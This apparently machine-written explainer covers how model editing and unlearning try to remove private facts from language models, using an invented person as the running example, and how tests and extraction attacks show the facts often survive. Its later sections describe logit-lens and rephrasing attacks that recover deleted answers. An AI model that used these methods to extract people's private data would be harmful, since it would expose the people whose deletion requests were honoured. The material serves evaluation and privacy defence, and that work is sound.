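# Testing whether a model edit has removed private information

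## What is a private association, and how does an edit try to remove it?

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Training on web text sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, and those weights come to hold facts about people as well as general knowledge. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) takes as its typical case a person whose name appears in a single Wikipedia article. A model may answer questions about that person correctly, and the person may want it to stop. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives individuals a broad right to have companies delete their personal data, but *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that lawyers and researchers still disagree about how it applies to trained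 models.

A model has no separate records that its developers can delete the way a company deletes a row from a database. They can leave the data out and train a new model, which is often prohibitively expensive, or they can make a small, targeted change to the existing model's weights, called a *model edit*. Model edits belong to a wider family of methods called *unlearning*, which are meant to make a trained model behave as if it had never been trained on certain data.

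Mara Velden, an invented person who serves as the example throughout, works at Northgate Clinic and has an e-mail address. Researchers usually write facts like these as triples (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, for example (Mara Velden, works at, Northgate Clinic). When the object is sensitive, the triple is a *private association*.

Mara Velden's employer is much easier to infer from other facts than her e-mail address is. The clinic where she works has a town, a director, a speciality and a staff, so a model that stores those facts can link her to it in several ways, and anyone who knows her town and profession could make a decent guess. Suppose her e-mail address begins with mv4471 and ends with the name of a large free provider. Almost no other fact leads to that address, and nobody would guess it.

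### From prompt to answer

A model first splits its prompt into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. Each token starts out as a vector, a list of numbers, and the model passes these vectors through a stack of *layers*. The vector for token $i$ after layer $l$ is a *hidden state*, $h_i^{(l)}$. Each layer adds two things to it:

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $a_i^{(l)}$ comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and $m_i^{(l)}$ comes from a feed-forward layer (MLP), which works on one token at a time. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If "North" gets the highest probability after "Mara Velden works at", the answer will probably begin with "North".

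An edit changes a model's weights, which otherwise stay the same from prompt to prompt. Hidden states exist only while the model processes a prompt, so someone who inspects them sees what the weights produce for that input.

Most attempts to edit facts aim at the feed-forward layers, which hold about two-thirds of the parameters. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed the reading behind this choice. Leaving out bias terms, a feed-forward layer computes

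$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = f(x K^\top)\,V$$

where $x$ is the input vector, $K$ and $V$ are weight matrices, and $f$ is a simple function such as one that sets negative numbers to zero. Each row of $K$ acts as a key. The better the input matches a key, the more the layer adds of the corresponding row of $V$, the value. *Key* and *value* remain current terms for these two matrices, for instance in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

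A model's memory combines many key-value pairs rather than storing each fact in its own pair, so no single pair holds the information about Mara Velden. Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model with 4,096 pairs in each layer and asked graduate students to look at the texts that most strongly activated 160 sampled keys. The students found a recognizable pattern for every key, but these were general patterns such as "ends with a time range" or "television shows". A typical input activated between 10 and 50 percent of the pairs in a layer. In at least about 68 percent of cases, the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every individual value in that layer.

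In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for where a model retrieves a fact. They ran 1,000 factual statements through GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and added noise to the subject's name in each. This lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Then they restored hidden states to their noise-free values, one at a time. Restoring the state at the last token of the subject's name, in a middle layer, recovered 8.7 points. Feed-forward layers accounted for most of the effect at that position. They hypothesized that when the model reaches the end of "Velden", the middle feed-forward layers write what the model has stored about her into the hidden state, and attention in higher layers then copies the relevant part to the end of the prompt.

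### A ROME edit, step by step

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng and colleagues built on this hypothesis, changes a single matrix $W$, the second feed-forward matrix of one middle layer. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, the default is layer 6. ROME treats the whole vector that enters $W$ as one key and the whole vector that leaves it as one value. Suppose we want the model to answer "Harbour School" instead of "Northgate Clinic".

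The procedure starts with the key. The editor runs the model on short texts that end in "Mara Velden", each with a different random opening, records the vector that enters $W$ at the last token of her name, and takes the average:

$$k_* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s)$$

In this formula, $s$ is the subject's name, $x_j$ is one of $N$ random openings (50 of them, two to ten tokens long) and $k(\cdot)$ is the recorded vector. The formula doesn't include the relation "works at", so her employer and her e-mail address share a key, and an edit to one alters a vector on which the other may depend. Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, confirmed that the key depends mostly on the subject. When they gave a Llama 3 model different prompts containing the same name, the hidden states at the edited layer were highly similar.

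Next comes the value. The editor searches for a vector $v_*$ that makes the model give the new answer when it takes the place of the layer's output at "Velden". The search minimizes, over candidate vectors $z$,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z[o^* \mid x_j + p] \;+\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_z[\,\cdot \mid p'\,]\,\big\|\,P[\,\cdot \mid p'\,]\big)$$

$P$ stands for the original model's probabilities and $P_z$ for its probabilities with $z$ substituted. The new answer is $o^*$, the prompt $p$ is "Mara Velden works at", and $p'$ is "Mara Velden is a". The first term falls as the new answer becomes more likely. The second term measures how much the model's general description of her has changed, and keeps that change small. No weights have changed at this point.

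The last step writes the pair into the matrix:

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - W k_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

$\hat W$ is the new matrix. $C$ summarizes the keys the layer normally receives (their uncentered covariance, estimated from Wikipedia text). The numerator of $\Lambda$ is the difference between the desired output $v_*$ and the current output $Wk_*$, and the denominator is a single number. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ cancels the denominator and gives exactly $v_*$. For any other key $k$, the output changes by $\Lambda$ times the number $(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k$, which measures how much the two keys overlap. The change has *rank one* because it is the product of one column and one row.

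In a two-dimensional example, let $C$ be the identity matrix, let $k_* = (1, 0)$, and suppose the layer now returns $(2, 0)$ where the editor wants $(0, 1)$. Then $\Lambda = (-2, 1)$. A key of $(0, 1)$ has no overlap with $k_*$, so its output stays the same. For a key of $(0.6, 0.8)$, the output shifts by 60 percent of $\Lambda$. That key could belong to a different person with a similar name, whose facts the edit would then partly change. It could also be Mara Velden's own key in an unusual context, in which case only part of the edit applies.

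ROME adds a term that overrides the edited layer's old output for one key, rather than finding the old association and removing it. The weights in every other layer do not change.

Anyone who tests a ROME edit should also record which version of the code produced it. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, found that the original code departed from the published formula by using the averaged key in some places and the key of the bare prompt in others. As a result, some single edits broke the whole model, which would repeat one word over and over. Correcting the code raised the combined edit score (on the measures defined below) for 5,000 successive edits to GPT-J from 57.5 to 80.2.

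### MEMIT: many facts, several layers

ROME edits one fact at a time. Its successor MEMIT, which Meng, Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, handles thousands together. For a single layer the change to the matrix is

$$\Delta = R K_1^\top \,(C_0 + K_1 K_1^\top)^{-1}$$

The columns of $K_1$ are the keys of the facts to be edited, and the columns of $R$ are the differences between the desired and current outputs. $C_0$ has the same role as $C$, but includes a multiplier that sets how strongly the edit preserves old associations. ROME requires the output for its one key to be exactly $v_*$, whereas MEMIT minimizes the total squared error over old and new associations, so the output for each new fact may differ slightly from its target.

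MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers, which in GPT-J are layers 3 to 8. The editor first finds a hidden state at layer 8 that would yield the new answer, then changes the layers from the bottom up. It changes layer 3 to close one-sixth of the gap between the present state and that target, layer 4 to close one-fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 closes the rest. It recomputes the hidden states after each change, because changing one layer alters the states above it. After 10,000 edits, GPT-J gave the new answer 96.7 percent of the time with MEMIT and 21.0 percent of the time with ROME, which made the edits one after another.

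The two methods are closely related when they edit a single fact. Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, derived both from one objective. When they restricted both methods to one layer of GPT-J, the combined scores were identical, at 92.34.

### Deleting with a tool made for replacing

Both methods need a new answer to write into the model. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) describes ROME's input as a prompt and a new desired output. A company that receives a deletion request from Mara Velden has no new employer to supply. ROME's inventors presented it as a way to study how models store facts, not as a way to protect privacy.

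Patil, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, adapted ROME and MEMIT to deletion by changing what the edit optimizes. They took three objectives from earlier work:

| Objective | What the edit does | Result it aims for after "Mara Velden works at" |
|---|---|---|
| Fact Erasure | Lowers the probability of the true answer | Anything except "Northgate Clinic" |
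| Empty Response | Raises the probability of a neutral reply | "I don't know", or a meaningless word |
| Error Injection | Raises the probability of a false answer | "Harbour School" |

Fact Erasure does not determine where the lost probability goes, and some of it may go to "Northgate Hospital" or to the name of the clinic's town. Empty Response can make a neutral reply almost certain and push every employer's probability close to zero, but the employers may stay in the same order, with Northgate Clinic ranked highest among them. Patil and colleagues tried both "I don't know" and the word "dummy" as the neutral reply, and "dummy" worked better. Error Injection may also leave the order of the other employers unchanged, and it adds a falsehood about a real person. Patil and colleagues include it only for comparison, since nobody wants a deployed model to give wrong answers to sensitive questions.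 If the private information is an e-mail address, the invented address might belong to someone else, who could then be harmed.

### What the usual scores measure

Two collections of facts dominate the experiments. zsRE contains short questions and answers from Wikipedia; the usual test takes 10,000 records, each with a fact, a rewording of it and an unrelated fact. Meng and colleagues built CounterFact because they found zsRE too forgiving. It has 21,919 records, and each pairs a true statement with a false replacement to which the unedited model gives a low probability, along with rewordings and prompts about neighboring subjects. On CounterFact the standard scores are these:

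- *Efficacy* is the share of edits after which the new answer is more probable than the old one on the prompt used for the edit.
- *Generalization* is the same share on reworded prompts.
- *Specificity* is the share of prompts about neighboring subjects, for whom the old answer is true, on which the old answer still beats the new one.

On GPT-J, ROME scored 99.9 percent for efficacy, 99.1 for generalization and 78.9 for specificity. These are good results for replacing a fact, but they leave large gaps for someone who wants to delete one. Efficacy compares the probabilities of two answers to one prompt, so an edit passes if "Harbour School" gets 0.31 and "Northgate Clinic" gets 0.30, even though a user who asked a few times would soon see the clinic. Generalization has the same weakness and uses only about two rewordings per record. It also doesn't test the reverse question. Meng and colleagues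 note that their edits work in one direction, so a prompt that starts from Northgate Clinic and asks for its staff would need a separate edit. Specificity measures damage to other facts, not leakage. The unedited GPT-J, which still had every old fact, scored 83.0 percent, higher than the edited model.

Fact Erasure has no new answer to compare with the old one, so a different measure has to stand in for efficacy. Patil and colleagues use the Rewrite Score. For an edit that lowers an answer's probability, the preprint version, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), gives it as

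$$1 - \frac{p(y \mid x; \mathcal{M}^*)}{p(y \mid x; \mathcal{M})}$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the true answer, $\mathcal{M}$ the original model and $\mathcal{M}^*$ the edited one. If the probability of "Northgate Clinic" falls from 0.60 to 0.003, the score is 0.995. With ROME on CounterFact, all three objectives in the table scored above 99 on a scale of 100. But the score still concerns one prompt and the final output, and an answer at 0.003 may rank above every other employer.

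The facts in these collections also differ from private ones because they are mostly public. Patil and colleagues kept only facts with one-token answers that the model could already give. For GPT-J, this left 587 facts from CounterFact and 454 from zsRE. Excluding answers the model couldn't give makes sense, since an edit can't delete what the model never stored. But an e-mail address is many tokens long, so results on one-token answers may not apply to it.

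### Suppression and removal

A model can score well after an edit either because the edit suppressed the information or because it removed it. In *suppression*, the model no longer gives the answer to some prompts, but a person with the right method can still recover it. In *removal*, nobody can recover the answer more easily than from a comparable model that never learned it. Bogen and colleagues class model editing with the methods that suppress outputs, along with extra training and output filters. Experiments also suggest suppression. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) concludes that ROME-style edits block the retrieval of stored knowledge without changing it, and *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) reports that an attack on several other unlearning methods recovered at least 88 percent of the original accuracy.

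Removal is defined by comparison with a *reference model*, one trained in the same way but without the private data. If Northgate is the only clinic in Mara Velden's town, a model trained without any text linking her to the clinic might still name it 3 times in 100 when given her town and profession. A successful edit would bring the edited model to about that rate, which the test must estimate, rather than to zero. A much lower rate would also be suspicious, because unusual avoidance of an answer is itself a clue. For her e-mail address, the reference rate is practically zero, so any recovery counts against the edit.

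*TOFU* provides an example of such a comparison. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each, and trained models on all of them. They then applied unlearning methods to 2, 10 or 20 of the authors and compared the results with reference models trained only on the others. Because the authors are fictional, the models could not have learned about them from any other source. Llama-2-7B still scored 0.36 out of 1 for overlap with the correct answers before it was trained on the profiles, and 0.98 afterwards. Similar wording alone can raise the score, and a tester who had not measured it before training might mistake that overlap for memory.

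Their main measure is the truth ratio. For each question, it divides the average probability of several wrong answers by the probability of a reworded right answer, with an adjustment for length. A low ratio means that the model still gives the right answer more probability, whatever it writes when asked. Maini and colleagues look past the written answer because a model can start to answer wrongly while the right answer keeps its old probability, which they describe as an "illusion of forgetting". The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the unlearned model's ratios with those of the reference model. When only two authors had to be forgotten, all four methods had p-values below 0.05, so the test still distinguished every unlearned model from the reference. With more authors to forget, some methods passed, but the resulting models were too damaged to use. A pass is weaker evidence than a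 failure here, because a high p-value shows only that the test found no difference.

*TOFU* deletes everything about a person. An edit usually targets one association, a case that Maini and colleagues leave to later work. For Mara Velden's employer, the right reference would be a model trained on the same text except whatever reveals where she works. If the model was trained on much of the web, somebody has to decide which text to leave out. The clinic's staff page should clearly be removed. A newspaper report that thanks "Mara from Northgate" for organizing a charity run probably should be too, but a search for her full name would miss it. Bogen and colleagues point out that retraining, the usual "gold standard", depends on such decisions about which data to remove. They add that even a perfectly retrained model may still produce a deleted phone number, because it has learned from other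 numbers what phone numbers look like.

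## How much does one passed prompt test show?

The simplest way to test an edit is to ask the edited model where Mara Velden works and check that the reply doesn't mention Northgate Clinic. Doing this once tests one wording in one context, usually an empty conversation, and produces one reply. In most published tests, that reply is also untypical because the model picks the most likely next token at every step, while many models in public use choose tokens partly at random. For example, Maini and colleagues compute TOFU's word-overlap scores on replies generated by always picking the most likely token.

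### Greedy and sampled replies

*Greedy decoding* means always taking the likeliest token. The same prompt then gives the same reply every time, which makes tests easy to repeat. *Sampled decoding* means drawing each token at random according to the model's probabilities, usually after two adjustments. The *temperature* $T$ sharpens or flattens the probabilities:

$$P_T(v) = \frac{P(v)^{1/T}}{\sum_u P(u)^{1/T}}$$

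Here $P(v)$ is the model's own probability for token $v$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A temperature of 1 leaves these probabilities unchanged, and as $T$ approaches 0, sampling approaches greedy decoding. *Top-p* then keeps only the smallest group of most likely tokens whose combined probability exceeds a chosen value.

Suppose that after an edit, the most likely continuation of "Mara Velden works at" is "Harbour", with probability 0.40. "North" is next at 0.20, and thousands of other tokens share the rest. Greedy decoding always gives "Harbour", so the edit passes no matter how many times the tester repeats the prompt. Sampling at temperature 1 gives "North" one time in five. At temperature 0.2, the ratio of North's probability to Harbour's falls from 1/2 to 1/32, and "North" comes up about 3 times in 100. With top-p set to 0.2, "North" never comes up, because "Harbour" alone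 exceeds the threshold.

With longer answers, greedy decoding can miss the reply that is most likely as a whole. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, gave the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model the first 50 tokens of a training text and checked whether it would produce the next 50. Greedy decoding reproduced the first 36. The correct 37th token ranked second, so greedy decoding chose a different one and diverged from the text. It would have completed the passage if it had chosen the correct token, because every later token ranked first. Sampling produced the entire passage with probability 16.2 percent, or about once in six tries.

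### The arithmetic of rare leaks

If each sampled reply leaks the answer with probability $q$, independently of the others, then the probability of at least one leak in $n$ replies is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If $q$, the probability that a reply names the clinic, is 0.02, a tester who reads one reply has a 98 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong. A tester who reads 100 replies will see the name at least once with probability $1-0.98^{100}$, or about 87 percent. It takes 35 replies to have a better than even chance of seeing it and 149 to have a 95 percent chance.

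The same formula gives an upper bound on the leak rate $q$ when a test finds no leaks. Suppose 100 sampled replies are all clean. Setting $(1-q)^{100}$ equal to 0.05 gives $q \approx 0.03$. If the true leak rate were higher than that, a clean run would happen less than 5 percent of the time, so 3 percent is the 95 percent upper bound. For $n$ clean replies, the bound is roughly $3/n$ once $n$ is reasonably large, so a tester needs about 3,000 clean replies to lower it to 0.1 percent. A single clean sampled reply only lowers the bound to 95 percent.

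In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) proposed bounds of this type for unlearning, using the Clopper–Pearson bound, which also covers runs with some leaks. They applied the bounds to a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. The information appeared to be gone when they tested greedy replies, but sampled replies still contained correct answers. For 38 percent of the questions, the upper bound on the leak rate was above 10 percent, though the measured rate may have been below 10 percent because the bound also depends on how many replies the tester collects. As Scholten and colleagues acknowledge, the bound holds only for the prompt and sampling settings that produced the replies.

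Testers who can read token probabilities can estimate how likely a model is to produce an exact string without generating many replies. They feed the model the prompt followed by Mara Velden's e-mail address and multiply the probabilities of the tokens in the address. Hayes and colleagues checked this method on 250 training examples by also generating 1,000 replies to each, and the two estimates agreed. The method works less well for Velden's employer, which a model can reveal in many different sentences.

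A company with many deletion requests has to consider them together. Suppose 1,000 people have each had an association deleted, and each association still leaks in 1 percent of replies about that person. One reply about each person will expose 10 people on average, and 100 replies about each will expose about 634. But the average leak rate would also be 1 percent if 10 people's associations leaked every time and the other 990 never did. In that case, 100 replies about each person would expose the same 10 people as one reply. The two situations need different repairs, but their average leak rate is the same.

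### Leak@k and the benchmarks

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, built a measure around the worst of several replies. Each reply gets a score $S$ between 0 and 1 for how much of the deleted answer it contains, and

$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{1\le j\le k} S_j\right]$$

which is the expected score of the most revealing of $k$ independent replies, averaged over the test questions. If the score is simply leak or no leak, leak@k is the probability of at least one leak in $k$ replies.

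They could have generated exactly $k$ replies and recorded the maximum, but the result would depend heavily on luck. Instead they generated $n = 200$ replies to each prompt and averaged over every possible group of $k$ among them. When $c$ of the replies leak, this comes to

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

With 4 leaks in 200 replies, for example, leak@10 is about 0.19.

They used three benchmarks:

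- **TOFU**, the collection of invented authors, with 400 questions about the 20 authors that a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters had to forget.
- **MUSE**, by Shi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, which tests the unlearning of news articles and books. Reisizadeh and colleagues used 100 questions about BBC news stories, with short keyword answers, and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.
- **WMDP**, from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The study used biology questions and a model called Zephyr-7B.

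Word overlap is a poor score for TOFU's full-sentence answers because a wrong reply can still score high. One reply that gave an author's genre as "fantasy" instead of historical fiction got 0.8 out of 1. For TOFU, Reisizadeh and colleagues had a second model judge whether the reply implied the true answer, but they kept word overlap for the short answers in MUSE.

None of the methods they tested is a ROME or MEMIT edit. All of them retrain the model on the material it should forget. GradDiff lowers the probability of the unwanted answers while training normally on the rest. NPO (negative preference optimization) minimizes

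$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_0$ are the probabilities that the new and the original model give to the unwanted answer $y$ after the question $x$, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the penalty responds. The pressure fades as the ratio falls, so NPO has less and less effect on an answer that is already unlikely. SimNPO is a variant that doesn't need the original model, and BLUR-NPO handles the balance between forgetting and retaining differently. RMU pushes hidden states toward a random direction.

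### How leakage grows with the number of replies

The table gives leak@k on TOFU with temperature and top-p both set to 1. The last column is the average score on the authors the model should retain, where higher is better. "Retrained" is the reference model, which was trained without data on the 20 authors.

| Model | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 128 | Retained authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 | 0.369 |
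| Retrained | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 | 0.382 |
| GradDiff | 0.261 | 0.570 | 0.835 | 0.364 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 | 0.369 |
| NPO+ENT | 0.246 | 0.514 | 0.764 | 0.377 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.552 | 0.350 |
| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.204 | 0.602 | 0.377 |
| PMC | 0.010 | 0.047 | 0.149 | 0.235 |
| RULE-GradDiff | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.041 | 0.397 |

Leakage rises steeply with the number of replies for nearly every method. LoUK, a method designed to change few parameters, leaks almost nothing in one reply but reveals 60 percent of the answers within 128. It leaks less than BLUR-NPO at first but more by 128 replies, so a ranking based on single replies can be wrong when an attacker asks repeatedly. NPO+ENT, which Scholten and colleagues introduced to reduce leakage under sampling, adds a term to NPO that makes replies less varied. Here it leaks slightly more than plain NPO.

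The retrained model scores 0.622, although it has nothing to leak. Many TOFU questions, such as those asking for a literary genre, probably have few plausible answers, so a model that answers 128 times will often give the right one. NPO's 0.745 is about 12 points above the retrained model's score, so it is a much smaller failure than it seems. BLUR-NPO and LoUK score below the retrained model. PMC and RULE score far below it, which means those models avoid the right answers more than a model that never learned them would.

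An average below the reference doesn't show that every fact was removed, though. One question asks for the full name of an author born in Tel Aviv on a certain date. At temperature 0.2 and top-p 1, the most revealing of the retrained model's 128 replies gave the wrong name, "Amos Golan". The NPO model produced the true name, Moshe Ben-David. A full name is hard to guess, so this is much better evidence of retained information than a correct genre would be.

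The growth is also slower than the simple formula predicts. If every question had NPO's average leak rate of 0.206, eight replies would reveal 84 percent of the answers, but the measured figure is 48 percent, so the leaks must be concentrated in some of the questions. Reisizadeh and colleagues divided the 400 questions by whether their greedy replies leaked the answer. With sampling, the 81 percent that had passed leaked in 10.7 percent of replies on average, up from zero, while those that had failed leaked in 62.4 percent, down from 100 percent. These changes nearly cancel, so the overall average rose only from 19.0 to 20.5 percent. Someone who compared only the averages would miss the leaks among the answers that had seemed safe.

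On MUSE, again with both settings at 1, NPO rose from 0.23 with one reply to 0.94 with 128, close to the original model's 0.97. GradDiff reached 0.93 and BLUR-NPO 0.79. Some of the increase comes from guessing here too. The retrained model gave the correct answer, 669, at least once in 64 replies when asked which bus route would replace route 666 to Hel in Poland. *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* (2025), the paper behind PMC, raises a different concern, which is that the MUSE questions cover only a very small part of the text that the model is supposed to forget.

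A flat curve can mislead because a model that can't answer properly also leaks nothing. On WMDP, RMU's leakage rose with $k$ when sampling was highly random, while NPO's stayed at 26 percent for every $k$ and every setting, about what random choice among four options would give. When Reisizadeh and colleagues added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the NPO model chose it 94 percent of the time, and its free-form replies were often gibberish.

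Across the benchmarks, top-p affected leakage more than temperature did. On TOFU, leakage hardly grew with $k$ at temperature 1 and top-p 0.2, but grew clearly at temperature 0.2 and top-p 1. This fits the "Harbour" example, in which a low top-p value makes sampling equivalent to greedy decoding. A test report that gives the number of replies but not these settings is therefore hard to interpret.

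### How far the proposed remedy helps

*Leak@k* proposes a remedy called RULE. After an initial round of unlearning, RULE samples 20 replies to each TOFU question, adds the ones that still reveal the answer to the data to be forgotten, and trains the model again. It does this three times, which takes about two hours. On TOFU, leak@128 fell to 0.041 with no loss on the retained authors. On MUSE, it fell only to 0.68, and the score on retained material dropped to 0.20, from 0.32 for the original model.

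Differences in how RULE was trained may explain much of the gap between the two experiments. On TOFU, RULE trained on the same questions that the test asked, and selected leaks with the same score that the test used. For MUSE, Reisizadeh and colleagues wrote new training questions that didn't overlap with the test. The near-zero result comes from the easier case, in which the developer knows exactly what the tester will ask. In their abstract for the ICML conference, Reisizadeh and colleagues call RULE "an initial step", which is about right.

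*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much of the same team, introduced another method, PARS, which trains a model so that the answers are harder to read from its hidden states. Models trained with PARS still had a leak@64 of 73.7 percent on TOFU and 80.6 percent on MUSE, compared with 84.3 and 96.4 percent for the original models.

### More replies or more prompts?

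Every prompt has its own leak rate, and collecting more replies to one prompt only measures that rate more precisely. Suppose one wording in twenty makes the model name Northgate Clinic 40 percent of the time, and the other nineteen never do. A tester who picks one wording at random and collects 1,000 replies has a 5 percent chance of finding the leak. Collecting ten replies to each of 100 randomly chosen wordings raises that chance to about 99 percent, with the same number of replies.

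Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, studied requests for dangerous information and found that much of the risk came from the few prompts most likely to elicit it. A small test set can easily miss those prompts. For unlearning, Rybak, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *REBEL*, used an automated search for better prompts and recovered up to 60 percent of the supposedly forgotten answers on TOFU. Tests can also differ in where they look for personal data. *K-Bench* (2026) examines six channels through which an AI agent's text can reveal it, and points out that TOFU and MUSE check only the final answer.

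### Does a rare leak matter?

A 2 percent leak is mostly harmless when an ordinary user asks only once, since hardly anyone will ask about Mara Velden and those who do will usually get a wrong answer. Hayes and colleagues even found that greedy tests can overstate the danger when queries are few. In their tests of a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on e-mails from its training data, greedy decoding extracted 1.3 percent of the examples. Sampling needed more than 17 queries per example to match that share, counting an example as extracted if it had at least an even chance of appearing. But with enough queries, the share extracted by sampling rose to about 9 percent.

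The harm depends partly on how many times an attacker can query the model. A company that runs the model on its own servers can limit the number of queries, although an attacker with several accounts may get around the limit. If the weights are available for download, the only limit is the cost of computing.

How much a passed test shows also depends on whether the attacker can recognize the right answer. Suppose 100 replies name 40 different employers, and two of the replies correctly name Northgate Clinic. The attacker learns little from the replies alone, but can phone the clinic and ask for her. If the clinic confirms that she works there, the 98 wrong replies no longer matter. Her e-mail address is easier to check, because the attacker can send a message to each candidate address. They may not need to, since an address as unusual as mv4471 is unlikely to appear twice in 100 replies by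 chance.

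## How often can a few guesses recover a deleted fact?

An *extraction attack* is a systematic attempt to get a stored answer out of a model. Patil and colleagues count an attack as successful if the true answer appears anywhere in a short list of guesses, because their study assumes an attacker who can check guesses and so doesn't need the model to be right every time.

They give three reasons for accepting a list of guesses. In what they call password attempts, the attacker can check several guesses, as a thief can at a login page. In parallel pursuit, the attacker acts on every guess without finding out which one is right, as when a harasser sends the same threat to 20 possible e-mail addresses. In verification by the data owner, Mara Velden or a regulator already knows the answer and wants to find out whether other people can still get it. If a known procedure reliably puts Northgate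 Clinic on a list of 20 employers, she has good reason to say that the company hasn't deleted that information.

The length of the list is the *candidate budget*, $B$. For $N$ deleted facts, the measure is

$$\text{AttackSuccess@}B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[\,y_i \in C_i\,]$$

where $y_i$ is the true answer to question $i$, $C_i$ is the attacker's list of $B$ guesses, and $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the answer is on the list and 0 if it isn't. The result is the share of deleted facts that the attack recovers. If the guesses are sampled replies to a single prompt, and each reply either leaks or doesn't, this is the same quantity as leak@k. But the guesses can also come from other prompts, or from inside the model. Earlier work on extraction usually allowed one guess, which Patil and colleagues consider too strict a standard for calling an attack successful.

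They distinguish *white-box* attackers, who have the weights and can read hidden states, as anyone can with a downloadable model, from *black-box* attackers, who can only send prompts and read randomly sampled replies.

### Guesses from the middle layers

A model normally turns only its last hidden state into token probabilities. The *logit lens*, an interpretability technique from 2020, applies the same conversion to the hidden state at an earlier layer $l$:

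$$D^{(l)} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{LayerNorm}(h^{(l)})\,W_U\big)$$

$W_U$ is the model's own output matrix, LayerNorm rescales the hidden state, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. Each layer adds to the hidden state, so $D^{(l)}$ is the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing. This prediction tends to move toward the final one from layer to layer.

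Patil and colleagues noticed that a deleted answer often ranked near the top in the middle layers but disappeared by the last one. They designed two white-box attacks to exploit this. The *head projection attack* collects the $k$ most likely tokens from each layer in a chosen set $L$, so its budget is $B = k|L|$. The *probability delta attack* computes the change in token probabilities between neighboring layers, $D^{(l+1)} - D^{(l)}$, and collects the tokens whose probabilities rise or fall the most, since an answer that appears in the middle layers and then vanishes must rise and then fall in probability.

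Suppose an Empty Response edit makes the model reply "dummy" to "Mara Velden works at". For simplicity, treat "Northgate" as one token. The logit lens might give these probabilities, with every other token below 0.01:

| Token | Layer 17 | Layer 18 | Layer 19 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| hospital | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Northgate | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
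| Harbour | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| dummy | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.75 |

A head projection attack that takes two tokens from each of layers 17, 18 and 19 has a budget of 6. It collects "the" and "hospital" from layer 17, "the" and "Northgate" from layer 18, and "dummy" and "hospital" from layer 19. Two of these are repeats, which leaves four different guesses, including the correct one, "Northgate". The attack would have failed with only layers 17 and 19. The probability delta attack could succeed here with a single guess, because "Northgate" rises by 0.12 between layers 17 and 18, more than any other token. "Northgate" also falls the most between layers 19 and 20.

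The choice of layers therefore matters a good deal, and Patil and colleagues tuned it on 100 separate facts. With a budget of 20 on GPT-J, the head projection attack did best with four tokens from each of layers 17 to 21. The probability delta attack did best with the two tokens whose probability rose most at each of ten layers (8, 9 and 16 to 23), ignoring those whose probability fell. A real attacker would also need practice facts with known answers, but could easily make these for an open model by deleting some well-known facts from a copy of the original.

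### Guesses from reworded prompts

The black-box attack, called *input rephrasing*, needs no access to hidden states. A second model rewords the prompt that the editor used, and the attacker samples several replies to each rewording. With $R$ rewordings and $S$ replies to each, the budget is $RS$. At a budget of 20, four rewordings with five replies each worked best. In the study's example, an edit deletes "Spain" as the continuation of "The Autonomous University of Madrid is in", and the attacker recovers it by asking which country the university is in.

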